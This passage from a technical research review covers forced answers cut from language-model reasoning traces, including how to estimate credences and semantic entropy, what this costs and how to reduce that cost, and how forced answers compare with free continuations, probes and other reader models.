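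Fiedler shows that errors in shared rates have an effect proportional to 1/Δ, so their effect is much larger when the judge is weak. The experiment did not involve reasoning traces, but early and late positions in a trace could differ in the same way, because a model may phrase its answers differently once it has worked out the details.

### Calibration along the trace

To check whether one set of rates is enough, a researcher can label pairs of forced answers from early, middle and late positions:

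1. Draw pairs at random from each stage, using many questions, so that common wordings appear as often as they do in the data.
2. Have people decide whether the answers in each pair mean the same, given the question. They should not see the judge's verdict, since this could influence them, a weakness that *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges in its own labelling.
3. Calculate the judge's two acceptance rates separately for each stage, and compare them.

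For the judge in the example, 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs per stage give a margin of error of about 0.12 on the difference in Δ between two stages. That is enough pairs to detect a large change but not to rule out a smaller one. Fiedler similarly warns that finding no clear difference does not prove that shared rates are safe. The two acceptance rates also need checking separately, because both could rise and leave Δ unchanged.

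Late positions may contain few non-matching pairs because the model's answers often agree by then. The false acceptance rate would then be estimated from very few labels, as it was for MovieLens. Drawing extra non-matching pairs from late positions helps, provided they reflect the kinds of disagreement that occur there. If the judge often confuses two leading answers, the error rate for that pair should be estimated separately.

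When the rates differ between stages, each stage needs its own correction. Another option is a method called PPI++, which starts from the hand-labelled share at a position and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts:

credence = labelled share + λ × (judge's share among all answers − judge's share among labelled answers).

Suppose 63% of the labelled answers mean Melbourne, and the judge accepts 57% of the labelled answers but 53% of all answers. With λ = 0.77, a suitable weight for the judge in the example, the estimate is 0.63 − 0.77 × 0.04, or 0.60. For a weak judge, λ approaches zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the hand labels instead of dividing by a small Δ. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ gave the correct direction but estimated the difference at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

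PPI++ needs labelled answers from every position, or from every group of positions that the researcher treats as alike. When a trace contains only a few dozen distinct strings, grouping them by hand is simpler. This removes the judge's errors and also shows which answer each credence belongs to.

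## What does it cost, and what makes it cheaper?

Forced answers take little compute to generate because each is only a few tokens long. Comparing their meanings can take far more, but most of the comparisons are unnecessary.

### The cost of one trace

The work consists of generating the answers, reading the text before each cut and judging which answers match. With P positions, n draws at each and an average answer length of a tokens,

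generated tokens = P × n × a

tokens read = total length of the P partial traces

judge calls = P × d × (d − 1).

Here d is the number of answers compared at each position. Testing every pair in both directions takes d × (d − 1) calls. The second formula applies when the software reads each partial trace once and reuses the result for every draw at that position. It leaves out the question and the forcing prompt, which are usually short.

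The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. The table gives the compute needed to cut a trace of that length after every sentence and draw 100 answers at each cut, assuming 10 tokens per answer.

| Work | Amount |
|---|---|
| Generating 14,400 forced answers | 144,000 tokens |
| Reading each partial trace once | 305,000 tokens |
| Testing all pairs of answers | 1.4 million judge calls |
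| For comparison: generating 14,400 free continuations | 30 million tokens |

The forced answers contain 34 times as many tokens as the trace. Generating them can take less than 34 times as long, because a graphics processor can generate many answers in parallel but has to generate the trace one token at a time. If free continuations average half the length of the trace, they need about 210 times as many tokens as forced answers. Bogdan and colleagues drew 100 of each per sentence for 20 traces. At these rates, the forced answers total about 3 million tokens and the continuations about 600 million.

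Judging which answers mean the same thing can be the largest expense. Comparing each of the 100 answers at a position with the other 99 takes 100 × 99 = 9,900 comparisons. If a prompted language model reads 100 tokens per comparison, including its instructions, it reads about 143 million tokens for the whole trace. Reading a token is much cheaper than generating one, because a model can process a whole text at once, but 143 million is still a thousand times the number of tokens in the forced answers.

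### Reading the trace only once

A language model computes numbers called keys and values for every token it reads, and uses them when it processes later tokens. Prefix caching stores these numbers and reuses them for any text that begins the same way.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so text added later cannot change them. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) uses this to argue that reusing them gives exactly the same output as reading the text again, provided the software always does the arithmetic in the same way. Reuse works only for the beginning of a text. If software read two halves of a trace separately and joined the results, the second half's keys and values would not reflect the first half.

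Without any reuse, the software would read a partial trace for every draw, or about 30 million tokens in the example. Reading each position's partial trace once for all its draws reduces this to 305,000 tokens. Each partial trace begins with all the shorter ones, so a single reading of the full trace covers every position and reduces the total to 4,200 tokens.

Serving programs come close to this. According to *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026), vLLM reuses stored text in whole blocks of 16 tokens, while SGLang matches it token by token. If the text is cut inside a block, vLLM has to read up to 15 tokens again, which adds up to roughly 1,100 tokens over all 144 positions.

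The time saved by caching depends on the workload. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found no gain for identical prompts that the software had already processed together in one batch, but a speed-up of 5.4 to 8.3 times when 40 queries shared a text of about 3,000 tokens. All the draws at one position have identical prompts, so if they run in one batch, caching may help mainly between positions.

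Caching can also change the output. When models generated the most probable token at each step, turning caching on changed the text for 30–52% of prompts, depending on the model. In a second test, on mathematics questions, Verma found that caching changed the average accuracy of three models only slightly, by −0.1 to +0.9 percentage points, although 1–2% of answers went from right to wrong.

Verma did not establish the cause. It could be small rounding differences, which can reverse a near tie between two tokens and so change the rest of the output. Forced answers already vary from draw to draw, so these differences matter only if they shift the answers' probabilities. The results suggest no large shift, but using the same cache setting at every position is still sensible.

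Even with caching, the model has to fetch the stored numbers for the whole partial trace from memory each time it generates a token, separately for every answer. *Read Once, Answer Many* (Zhao and Flanigan, 2026) lets many answers share each fetch without influencing one another. For 64 to 256 questions about a document of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, this made CodeLlama-7B 3.7 times faster on one graphics processor and about 6 times faster on another. Models with grouped-query attention, a common design that stores fewer numbers per token, became only 1.3 to 1.9 times faster. Partial traces averaging 2,100 tokens would probably gain less because they are much shorter than these documents.

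### Fewer judge calls

Short answers often repeat. If the 100 answers at a position contain only eight distinct strings, comparing those takes 8 × 7 = 56 calls instead of 9,900. At that rate, the whole trace takes about 8,000 calls. Pooling the strings from all positions saves more because the same strings recur, and it also keeps the clusters consistent. A trace with 40 distinct strings would need 1,560 calls.

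Removing duplicates adds no error if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair. If its verdicts vary, one wrong verdict on a common string puts all of that string's draws in the wrong group, so the most frequent strings are worth checking by hand.

Comparing each answer with only one representative per cluster further reduces the number of calls, as does replacing the judge with embeddings. The table assumes three clusters of answers.

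| Method | 100 answers, duplicates kept | 8 distinct strings |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, both directions | 9,900 calls | 56 calls |
| Representatives only | At most 588 calls | At most 36 calls |
| Embeddings | 100 encoder passes | 8 encoder passes |

If answers are compared only with cluster representatives, a single wrong verdict can put an answer in the wrong cluster. For eight strings, this saves about 20 calls, which is hardly worth the risk. The saving is much larger for long answers that almost never repeat. A safer way to save calls is to skip the second direction whenever the first test fails, since the pair can no longer match.

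Embedding the answers takes one encoder pass per answer instead of one judge call per comparison, but a general encoder often gives contradictory answers high similarity scores. The encoder that Hoche and colleagues retrained reduces this problem, so it is a reasonable choice for thousands of different full-sentence answers. For a few dozen short strings, using a good judge already takes little compute.

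### Fewer positions

Cutting after every fourth sentence instead of after every sentence reduces the number of draws by three quarters. But it can miss a change that reverses before the next cut, such as a brief rise in the model's credence in Sydney.

If a change in credence lasts, a coarse search can find it with fewer draws. Suppose a researcher draws 100 answers at each of ten positions, about 14 sentences apart, and the model's credence in Melbourne jumps between two of them. The researcher can then sample halfway between those two and keep halving the interval that contains the jump, which finds the sentence where it happened after about four more positions. This takes about 1,400 draws in total, compared with 14,400 for sampling at every sentence.

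Stopping at the first sign of agreement is riskier. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) simulated a rule that stops a trace once three trial answers in a row agree and the model gives them high probability. The rule stopped 1,477 of 1,500 traces, and only 50.5% of the answers at those points were correct. When the same traces ran to the end, 90.7% were correct, so a researcher who skipped all later positions would have missed a change in at least two in five answers.

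### Stopping when the leader is clear

Sampling can also end early at a single position. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a rule that uses only the counts of the two most frequent answers, v₁ and v₂. It estimates the probability that the leader would stay ahead if sampling continued for ever:

P(θ > 0.5), where θ follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution.

Here θ is the leading answer's share of the draws that go to either of the two answers. Four draws that all agree give 0.97, so a threshold of 0.95 would end sampling there. The twelve Melbourne and six Canberra answers in the Australian example give only 0.92, so sampling would continue.

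*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) explains that such rules are meant to identify the most probable answer. They do not measure its credence well. An answer with a credence of 0.60 comes up four times in a row 13% of the time, which gives an estimate of 1.

Early stopping also biases the shares. Suppose two answers have credences of 0.80 and 0.20, and the researcher stops after four draws if they all agree but otherwise continues to twenty. The estimate for the first answer averages 0.86, because sampling ends early mostly when that answer has been unusually frequent. One remedy is to use the first few draws only to decide how many more to take, and to estimate the credence from the later ones.

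If the researcher checks the counts after every draw, each check is another chance for a wrong answer to appear clearly ahead. Anytime-valid rules limit the probability of such an error however often the researcher checks. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) mentions two such rules. MMC establishes that an answer has more than half the probability, and CITE establishes that an answer is the single most probable one.

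### Stopping when the entropy is clear

Other methods stop sampling when they have estimated the entropy precisely enough. The Bayesian method by Ciosek and colleagues detected wrong answers as well as the method by Farquhar and colleagues with 53% as many samples. An earlier version of the Ciosek paper gave 59%.

Their method can work with a single draw because the probability of a string sets a minimum for the credence in its meaning. If the complete string "Melbourne" has a probability of 0.97, for instance, the credence in Melbourne is at least 0.97, so the entropy must be low. Needing fewer draws is especially useful for short forced answers late in a trace. The method also avoids a weakness of stopping rules based on counts, which can stop too early when several draws match by chance.

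*Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that does not need a separate set of questions to learn how many meanings are typical. It starts with one answer and estimates the number of meanings from the probability of that answer's most important words, with less probable words giving a higher estimate. To find new meanings faster, it replaces important words, as Aichberger and colleagues do, and weights each resulting answer by the probability of the new word.

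Sun and colleagues tested three models on four question sets. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers, calculated from their results.

| Method | 2 answers per question | 5 answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Strongest existing method | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Adaptive Bayesian method | 0.80 | 0.86 |

With an average of two answers per question, the new method performed as well as ordinary semantic entropy did with five. Only part of the gain came from varying the number of answers per question. For one model on TriviaQA, sampling exactly two answers for every question but keeping the Bayesian estimate lowered the AUROC from 0.855 to 0.798, and also removing the Bayesian estimate lowered it to 0.759.

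These figures measure how well errors are detected, not how accurate the entropies are. A study of credences can still vary the number of draws but should leave out the word replacement, which would distort the counts.

### Dividing a fixed budget

When the total number of draws is fixed, sampling at more positions means fewer draws at each. The table compares two ways to divide 1,000 draws among positions in the 144-sentence trace.

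| | 100 positions, 10 draws each | 10 positions, 100 draws each |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between cuts | 1.4 sentences | 14 sentences |
| Standard error for a credence of 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Chance of missing an answer with credence 0.10 | 35% | Under 0.01% |
| Shortfall of plug-in entropy with three answers | About 0.1 nats | About 0.01 nats |

Sampling at many positions is better for locating a large change. If Melbourne's credence jumps from 0.20 to 0.80, the difference is more than three times its standard error even with ten draws on each side, and the jump can be located to within a sentence or two. With only ten positions, the jump would be obvious but could lie anywhere within 14 sentences. Using few positions, with more draws at each, is better for finding rare answers or measuring the distribution at points chosen in advance.

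Ten draws per position can still give precise credences where the credences are stable, because the shares from neighbouring positions can be averaged. Averaging ten entropies does not remove the downward bias that McCabe and Huang describe, because each entropy tends to be too low. Adding up the counts first and calculating one entropy from the total works better. But if the credences differ between these positions, the combined entropy will be higher than the average of the true entropies.

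The samples do not have to be spread evenly. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) proves that fewer samples are enough to estimate the remaining entropy when a model's possible next steps are similar. The proof concerns answers the model reaches by further reasoning and assumes that similar steps leave similar amounts of uncertainty.

A more direct rule for forced answers is to make the number of draws at each position proportional to √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the credence of one answer. This minimises the average squared error of the estimates of p over all positions. A position where p is 0.50 should get 2.3 times as many draws as one where it is 0.95. Since p is unknown at first, the rule requires a rough estimate from a small pilot sample.

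### Predicting the estimate without sampling

A trained probe can avoid almost all sampling. Kossen and colleagues built semantic entropy probes, which use a model's internal activity to predict whether the entropy of its answers is high or low. They trained the probes on labels computed from ten sampled answers per question. After training, a probe needs only one pass of the model, whereas sampling typically multiplies the computation needed to answer by five to ten.

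Errors in the labels carry over to the probe. If the judge splits long answers into too many clusters, the probe can learn to predict high entropy whenever the model is about to give a long answer. An error of the same size on every question would do less harm, because Kossen and colleagues set the boundary between high and low entropy from the estimates themselves.

The entropy probes were tested on whole questions, so using them partway through a trace would require new training data from sampled positions. Entropy alone does not identify the leading answer, so a probe would mainly help choose the positions where it is worth drawing a hundred forced answers.

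## What have forced answers shown, and do they match what the model would conclude?

A forced answer usually matches the model's eventual answer when the question needs little reasoning, as on tests of recall. In multi-step mathematics the two often differ, because the eventual answer depends on steps the model has not yet written. Most of the evidence comes from questions with fixed options or numerical answers. Only two of the tasks below, writing search queries and forecasting events, have free-text answers.

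### How often the forced answer changes

Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed in only 32% of traces, averaged over four tasks. The tasks differ greatly:

| Task | Type of answer | What they recorded | Traces with a change | Changes per trace | Changes after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Fixed options | Most probable option | 41.4% | 3.6 | 0.6 |
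| Numerical questions | Numbers | Most probable token | 80.6% | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| Search queries | Free text | One sampled query | 46.5% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Choice of tool | Fixed list | One generated tool call | 2.3% | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The smoothing removes brief changes by accepting a new answer only once it has lasted for several sentences. Averaged equally over the four tasks, 43% of traces contain a change before smoothing and 37% after, so the published 32% probably weights the tasks by size. Any such average depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because the model almost never changed its choice of tool but changed its answer to four in five numerical questions.

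The figure of 760 tokens written after the model's last change also seems to come from smoothed traces, since the simple average over the tasks is 756 tokens after smoothing and 549 before.

Sampling noise can change only the search queries and tool calls, because only they come from generated text. The other answers are the most probable option or token, which is always the same for the same text. Yet the numerical answers were the least stable. On average, the model left an answer and returned to it within a few sentences 3.4 times per trace. These reversals must come from the added text, perhaps because two answers were nearly tied or because the model repeated a number it had just written.

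These counts are based only on the leading answer, so they leave out a rise in credence from 0.51 to 0.95 but may include a drop from 0.51 to 0.49. If a number spans several tokens, its later digits can also change while the most probable first token stays the same.

On three harder question sets, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the leading forced answer last changed. This supports a narrower claim than Datta and colleagues' conclusion that models decide early and then explain, because the later text may still have raised the model's credence in that answer or ruled out an alternative. Some of the later text was clearly unnecessary, though. Using a small trained network to choose when to stop Qwen3-4B saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

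### Entropy at the end of a trace

Feng and colleagues tracked the entropy of the forced answers, instead of the leading answer, in traces from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-8B. The questions came from HARP, a collection of American math competition problems, and had no answer options. Entropy fell along the trace in much the same way at every level of difficulty, and it ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong.

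Low entropy at the end therefore shows that the model has settled on an answer, but not that the answer is correct. For this reason, Feng and colleagues left entropy out of their search for features that distinguish good reasoning from bad. Low entropy at the end is not very surprising, because most traces state an answer before they end, and a forced answer can repeat it. Entropy is more informative before the text states the answer.

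### Which sentences move the answer

Bogdan and colleagues used the KL divergence between forced answers before and after each sentence to find which sentences matter most. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on mathematics questions that it solves between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Sentences that carry out a calculation produced the largest shifts.

The ranking changed when the researchers let the model continue freely and compared its final answers with and without each sentence. By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express doubt about earlier steps mattered most, and calculations mattered less.

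A plan often makes the later calculation almost certain. For example, once the model plans to convert a number to decimal, it will nearly always carry out the conversion. The likely final answer therefore changes when the model makes the plan, but the forced answer changes only when the result appears.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, which gives 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model starts to convert the number to decimal instead. Free continuations become much more accurate there, but forced answers do not. The model reaches 19 only in sentences 34 to 41, after finding that the number is 419,430.

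The same thing can happen in the Australian example. The table gives invented probabilities of Melbourne at three positions in the trace.

| Last words before the cut | Forced answers | Free continuations |
|---|---|---|
| "Its capital is Canberra" | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| "but I should check when the government moved there." | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| "Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927." | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The sentence where the model decides to check changes the free continuations most, from 0.55 to 0.95, while the sentence giving the date changes the forced answers most, from 0.60 to 0.97. A researcher who used the forced answers to find which sentence led the model to Melbourne would therefore pick the wrong one.

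For this reason, Bogdan and colleagues consider the free continuations more informative. Their main comparison uses only 20 traces from one model, but the explanation should apply whenever a model reliably carries out its plans.

### Forecasts before any reasoning

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared forced and free answers, both written as free text. Their model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, predicts events such as where a court will hold a hearing, usually with news articles in the prompt. To force an answer, the researchers gave the model an empty reasoning section followed by the start of an answer field, so it had to answer before any reasoning. They drew ten forced answers and ten free ones for each question.

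The forced answer matched the most common free answer on 67% of the 302 main test questions. On two other sets, which were less similar to the training data, it matched on 64% and 56%. Chance probably explains some of the mismatches. If forced and free answers both had credences of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the most common answers in two batches of ten would agree only about 73% of the time. Comparing two batches of free answers would show how much agreement to expect.

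When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer on only 4% of questions and to the same wrong answer on 72%. Reasoning mainly made the model more certain: on two thirds of questions, the leading answer had a higher probability after reasoning. The confidence the model stated in words was nearly the same with or without reasoning.

Sarfati and colleagues also computed the entropy of the forced answers, using the probabilities of the eight most likely ones. They divided the questions into thirds by this entropy:

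| Entropy before reasoning | Accuracy of forced answers | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 54% | 56% |
| Middle third | 35% | 39% |
| Highest third | 9% | 13% |

Here, low entropy is associated with correct answers, unlike at the end of the mathematics traces. Entropy before reasoning reflects how much information the model has about a question, including information from the articles. By the end of a trace, the model has usually picked an answer, whether or not it had enough information.

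Reasoning added no more than four percentage points in any third, so a forced answer could miss little. Forecasts depend mainly on knowledge and the evidence in the prompt. The 67% is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the model has to work out the answer.

### Recall questions and hard science questions

Boppana and colleagues compared easier and harder questions with four lettered options, using DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They read the model's probability for each letter, so their forced answers have no sampling noise. The easier set, MMLU-Redux, mostly tests recall, and the harder set, GPQA-Diamond, contains graduate-level science questions.

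They used two other methods to predict the final answer from a partial trace. One was a probe of the model's internal activity. The other was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text and could decline to predict.

On MMLU-Redux, forced answers and probes were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how fast each method's accuracy rose along the trace, and the table gives the difference in this rate between forced answers and the monitor.

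| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.334 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means both methods improved at about the same rate. The values on MMLU-Redux are large because forced answers had little room to improve, while the monitor had a lot.

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions performative because the model is already confident but writes as if it were still working towards an answer. But the size of the gap depends partly on the monitor, which was told not to solve the question itself and to decline to answer if the text showed no clear preference. A less cautious monitor would probably have found the answer earlier.

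The probes are valuable evidence because they use activity the model produced while writing the trace, without interrupting it. When they predict the same answer that forcing produces, the forcing prompt cannot be the only source of that answer.

Forced answers and probes sometimes diverge. In distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers were about as accurate as probes in the first half of the trace but became less accurate in the second half. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a forced answer may depend too much on whatever the model is computing where the trace is cut. If so, a fall in the forced credence doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less likely to reach the same conclusion.

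Doubts in the text seem to reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence in the final answer never fell below 90%. These traces contained fewer than half as many reversals, realisations and second thoughts per step as the others.

### When free reasoning leads elsewhere

Forced and free answers can differ widely in older, smaller models. Experiments published in 2025 gave three-option arithmetic questions to Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, none trained to write long reasoning traces. When the original reasoning was correct, all but the smallest model nearly always reached the correct option if they continued freely from any sentence in it. Forced answers were barely more accurate 60–80% of the way through the reasoning than at the start, and improved only near the end, once it had produced the number.

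Probes of these models also stayed close to chance until the number appeared. The final answer was highly predictable because the models carried out the steps reliably, but there was little sign that they represented it in advance.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* compares forced answers with the same trace's final answer. Across two reasoning models and three sets of mathematics problems, it recorded the first point at which several forced answers in a row agreed. Half of these points fell within the first tenth of the trace. The agreed answers were correct 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the completed traces.

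Requiring longer agreement helped but did not solve the problem. Even when twelve forced answers in a row had to agree, the model later abandoned 10.6% of the agreed answers (216 cases). In 155 of these cases it went from a wrong answer to the correct one, in 45 it replaced one wrong answer with another, and in only 16 it went from the correct answer to a wrong one. So when free reasoning departs from a stable forced answer, it usually reaches a better one.

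The rest of a trace is only one sample from the continuation distribution. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimated that distribution for 16 models on four sets of multiple-choice or numerical questions by drawing 16 continuations after every 16 tokens. They distinguish, for example, "rescues", in which the correct answer starts behind and ends ahead, from "escapes", in which it starts ahead and loses its lead. Models with similar accuracy had different mixtures of these patterns. The categories would mean something else for forced answers, where a "rescue" may show only that the model has now written down a calculation it was going to make anyway.

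### What a forced answer might mean

Suppose a model's forced answers give Melbourne a credence of 0.60. The model may already have leaned towards Melbourne before the forcing prompt. Alternatively, it may have had no preferred answer when it was interrupted, and guessed because it had to answer. Or any competent reader might infer Melbourne from the question and the text so far, in which case we would learn little from the credence about the model that wrote the trace.

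More than one of these explanations can apply at the same position, but they lead to different expectations:

| Test | Present leaning | Guess under interruption | Inference from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use another neutral forcing prompt | Similar credences | Often different credences | Similar credences |
| Give the same text to another model | Different credences if the models' knowledge or preferences differ | Hard to predict | Similar credences |
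| Probe the model's activity before the cut | Same leading answer | No clear leading answer | Same leading answer, if the model has already made the inference |

Comparing forced answers with free continuations cannot establish whether the forced answers reflect the model's credences at that point. A model can lean towards Canberra when forced to answer and still conclude Melbourne after it recalls a date. A forced answer that is only a guess can also match the final answer.

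### Changing the forcing prompt

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* contains the largest test of prompt wording, comparing two forcing prompts at 46,360 positions in mathematics traces. The two prompts produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Their answers were almost equally accurate overall, so neither prompt was simply defective. The paper concludes that early forced answers are often placeholders that the model gives because it has to answer.

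How strongly the figures support this depends on how the model produced each answer. If it always gave its most probable answer, the disagreement comes from the wording. If it sampled at random, much of the disagreement could be chance, since two draws with the *same* prompt also differ 54% of the time in the Australian example. Early disagreement would then show only that no answer is far more probable than the others.

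The paper has other evidence that some forced answers are placeholders. Two annotators examined 134 cases in which repeated forced answers agreed on a wrong answer. They judged that the model had settled on that answer in only 24.6% of cases and had not settled on any answer in 56.7%. They judged the other 18.7% to be artefacts of the answer format. In one trace, ten forced answers in a row were 37, but the model went on to find the correct answer, 46.

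These labels cover one 7-billion-parameter model on one question set, with a short limit on its reasoning. The annotators also had to infer from the text whether the model had settled, and the text may not reveal this. Still, the cases show why a repeated answer along a trace is weak evidence that the model has reached a conclusion. Each position adds only a little text to the one before, so the same guess can easily recur.

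### Giving the trace to another model

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tested how much a reader can infer from the text of a reasoning trace alone. They took traces from three reasoning models, cut each into ten parts and gave increasingly long portions to four weaker models. The weaker models either had to answer immediately or could continue the reasoning before answering.

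AIME answers are whole numbers, MMLU-Pro answers are lettered options, and a ZebraLogic answer is a complete table of facts that fit the puzzle's clues. For each set, the researchers found the first portion of the text that led a reader to the correct answer and checked whether the text had already stated that answer. The table gives the share of cases in which the reader was correct before the text stated the answer.

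| Question set | Forced answers | Free reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | – |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |

On AIME, the forced readers almost always needed to see the answer in the trace before they could give it. Their accuracies rose nearly together, even though their accuracy with their own reasoning ranged from 16% to 46%. So whether a forced answer is correct on these problems depends mainly on the text and hardly at all on which model reads it. When allowed to reason freely, the same readers could usually complete the solution before the trace stated the answer.

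On MMLU-Pro, the readers' forced accuracy differed before they received any of the trace, and the differences persisted through much of it. The readers' own knowledge clearly affected their answers, so forced answers to such questions can provide information about the model that gives them.

ZebraLogic falls in between. On average, the text already contained 82.8% of the table's entries when a forced reader first solved a puzzle, compared with 37.7% when the reader could reason freely. Forced readers could fill in the last few entries but could not work through a largely unsolved puzzle.

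The AIME figure may be somewhat too extreme. The researchers treated the answer as stated once the correct number appeared anywhere in the trace, and a small number can appear by coincidence. The readers were also weaker than the models that wrote the traces, and those models might have been able to infer an answer earlier. A direct test would be to force answers from the writer at the same positions and compare its credences with the readers'.

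*The Last Word Often Wins* reports how often a model could answer correctly from its own partial reasoning. Among questions the model eventually answered correctly, it could give the correct answer after the first step only 3.5% of the time (95% interval 1.4% to 8.8%). Accuracy then rose gradually with each step. On these questions, there is no sign that the model had the correct answer from the start and only wrote it out later.

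Free continuations also depend on the text they continue. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) gave partial traces from Qwen3-32B to the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B and let it continue the reasoning. With as little as 20% of the trace, the smaller model began to solve problems it had previously failed. It could also use traces from GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different family. A continuation distribution therefore reflects both the ideas already in the trace and the ability of the model that continues it.

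Two models may agree on an answer because both knew it beforehand, rather than because the text contains it. A researcher can check this by drawing forced answers from both models with and without the trace. For example, without the trace, the writer might give Melbourne a credence of 0.40 and the reader might give it 0.10. If the trace raises these to 0.60 and 0.58, the text is enough to make Melbourne the leading answer even for a model that did not favour it before. If the reader stays at 0.10, the writer's 0.60 must depend on something the reader lacks, such as knowledge of Australian history. Repeating the comparison with a second forcing prompt would show whether the 0.60 depends on the prompt's wording.
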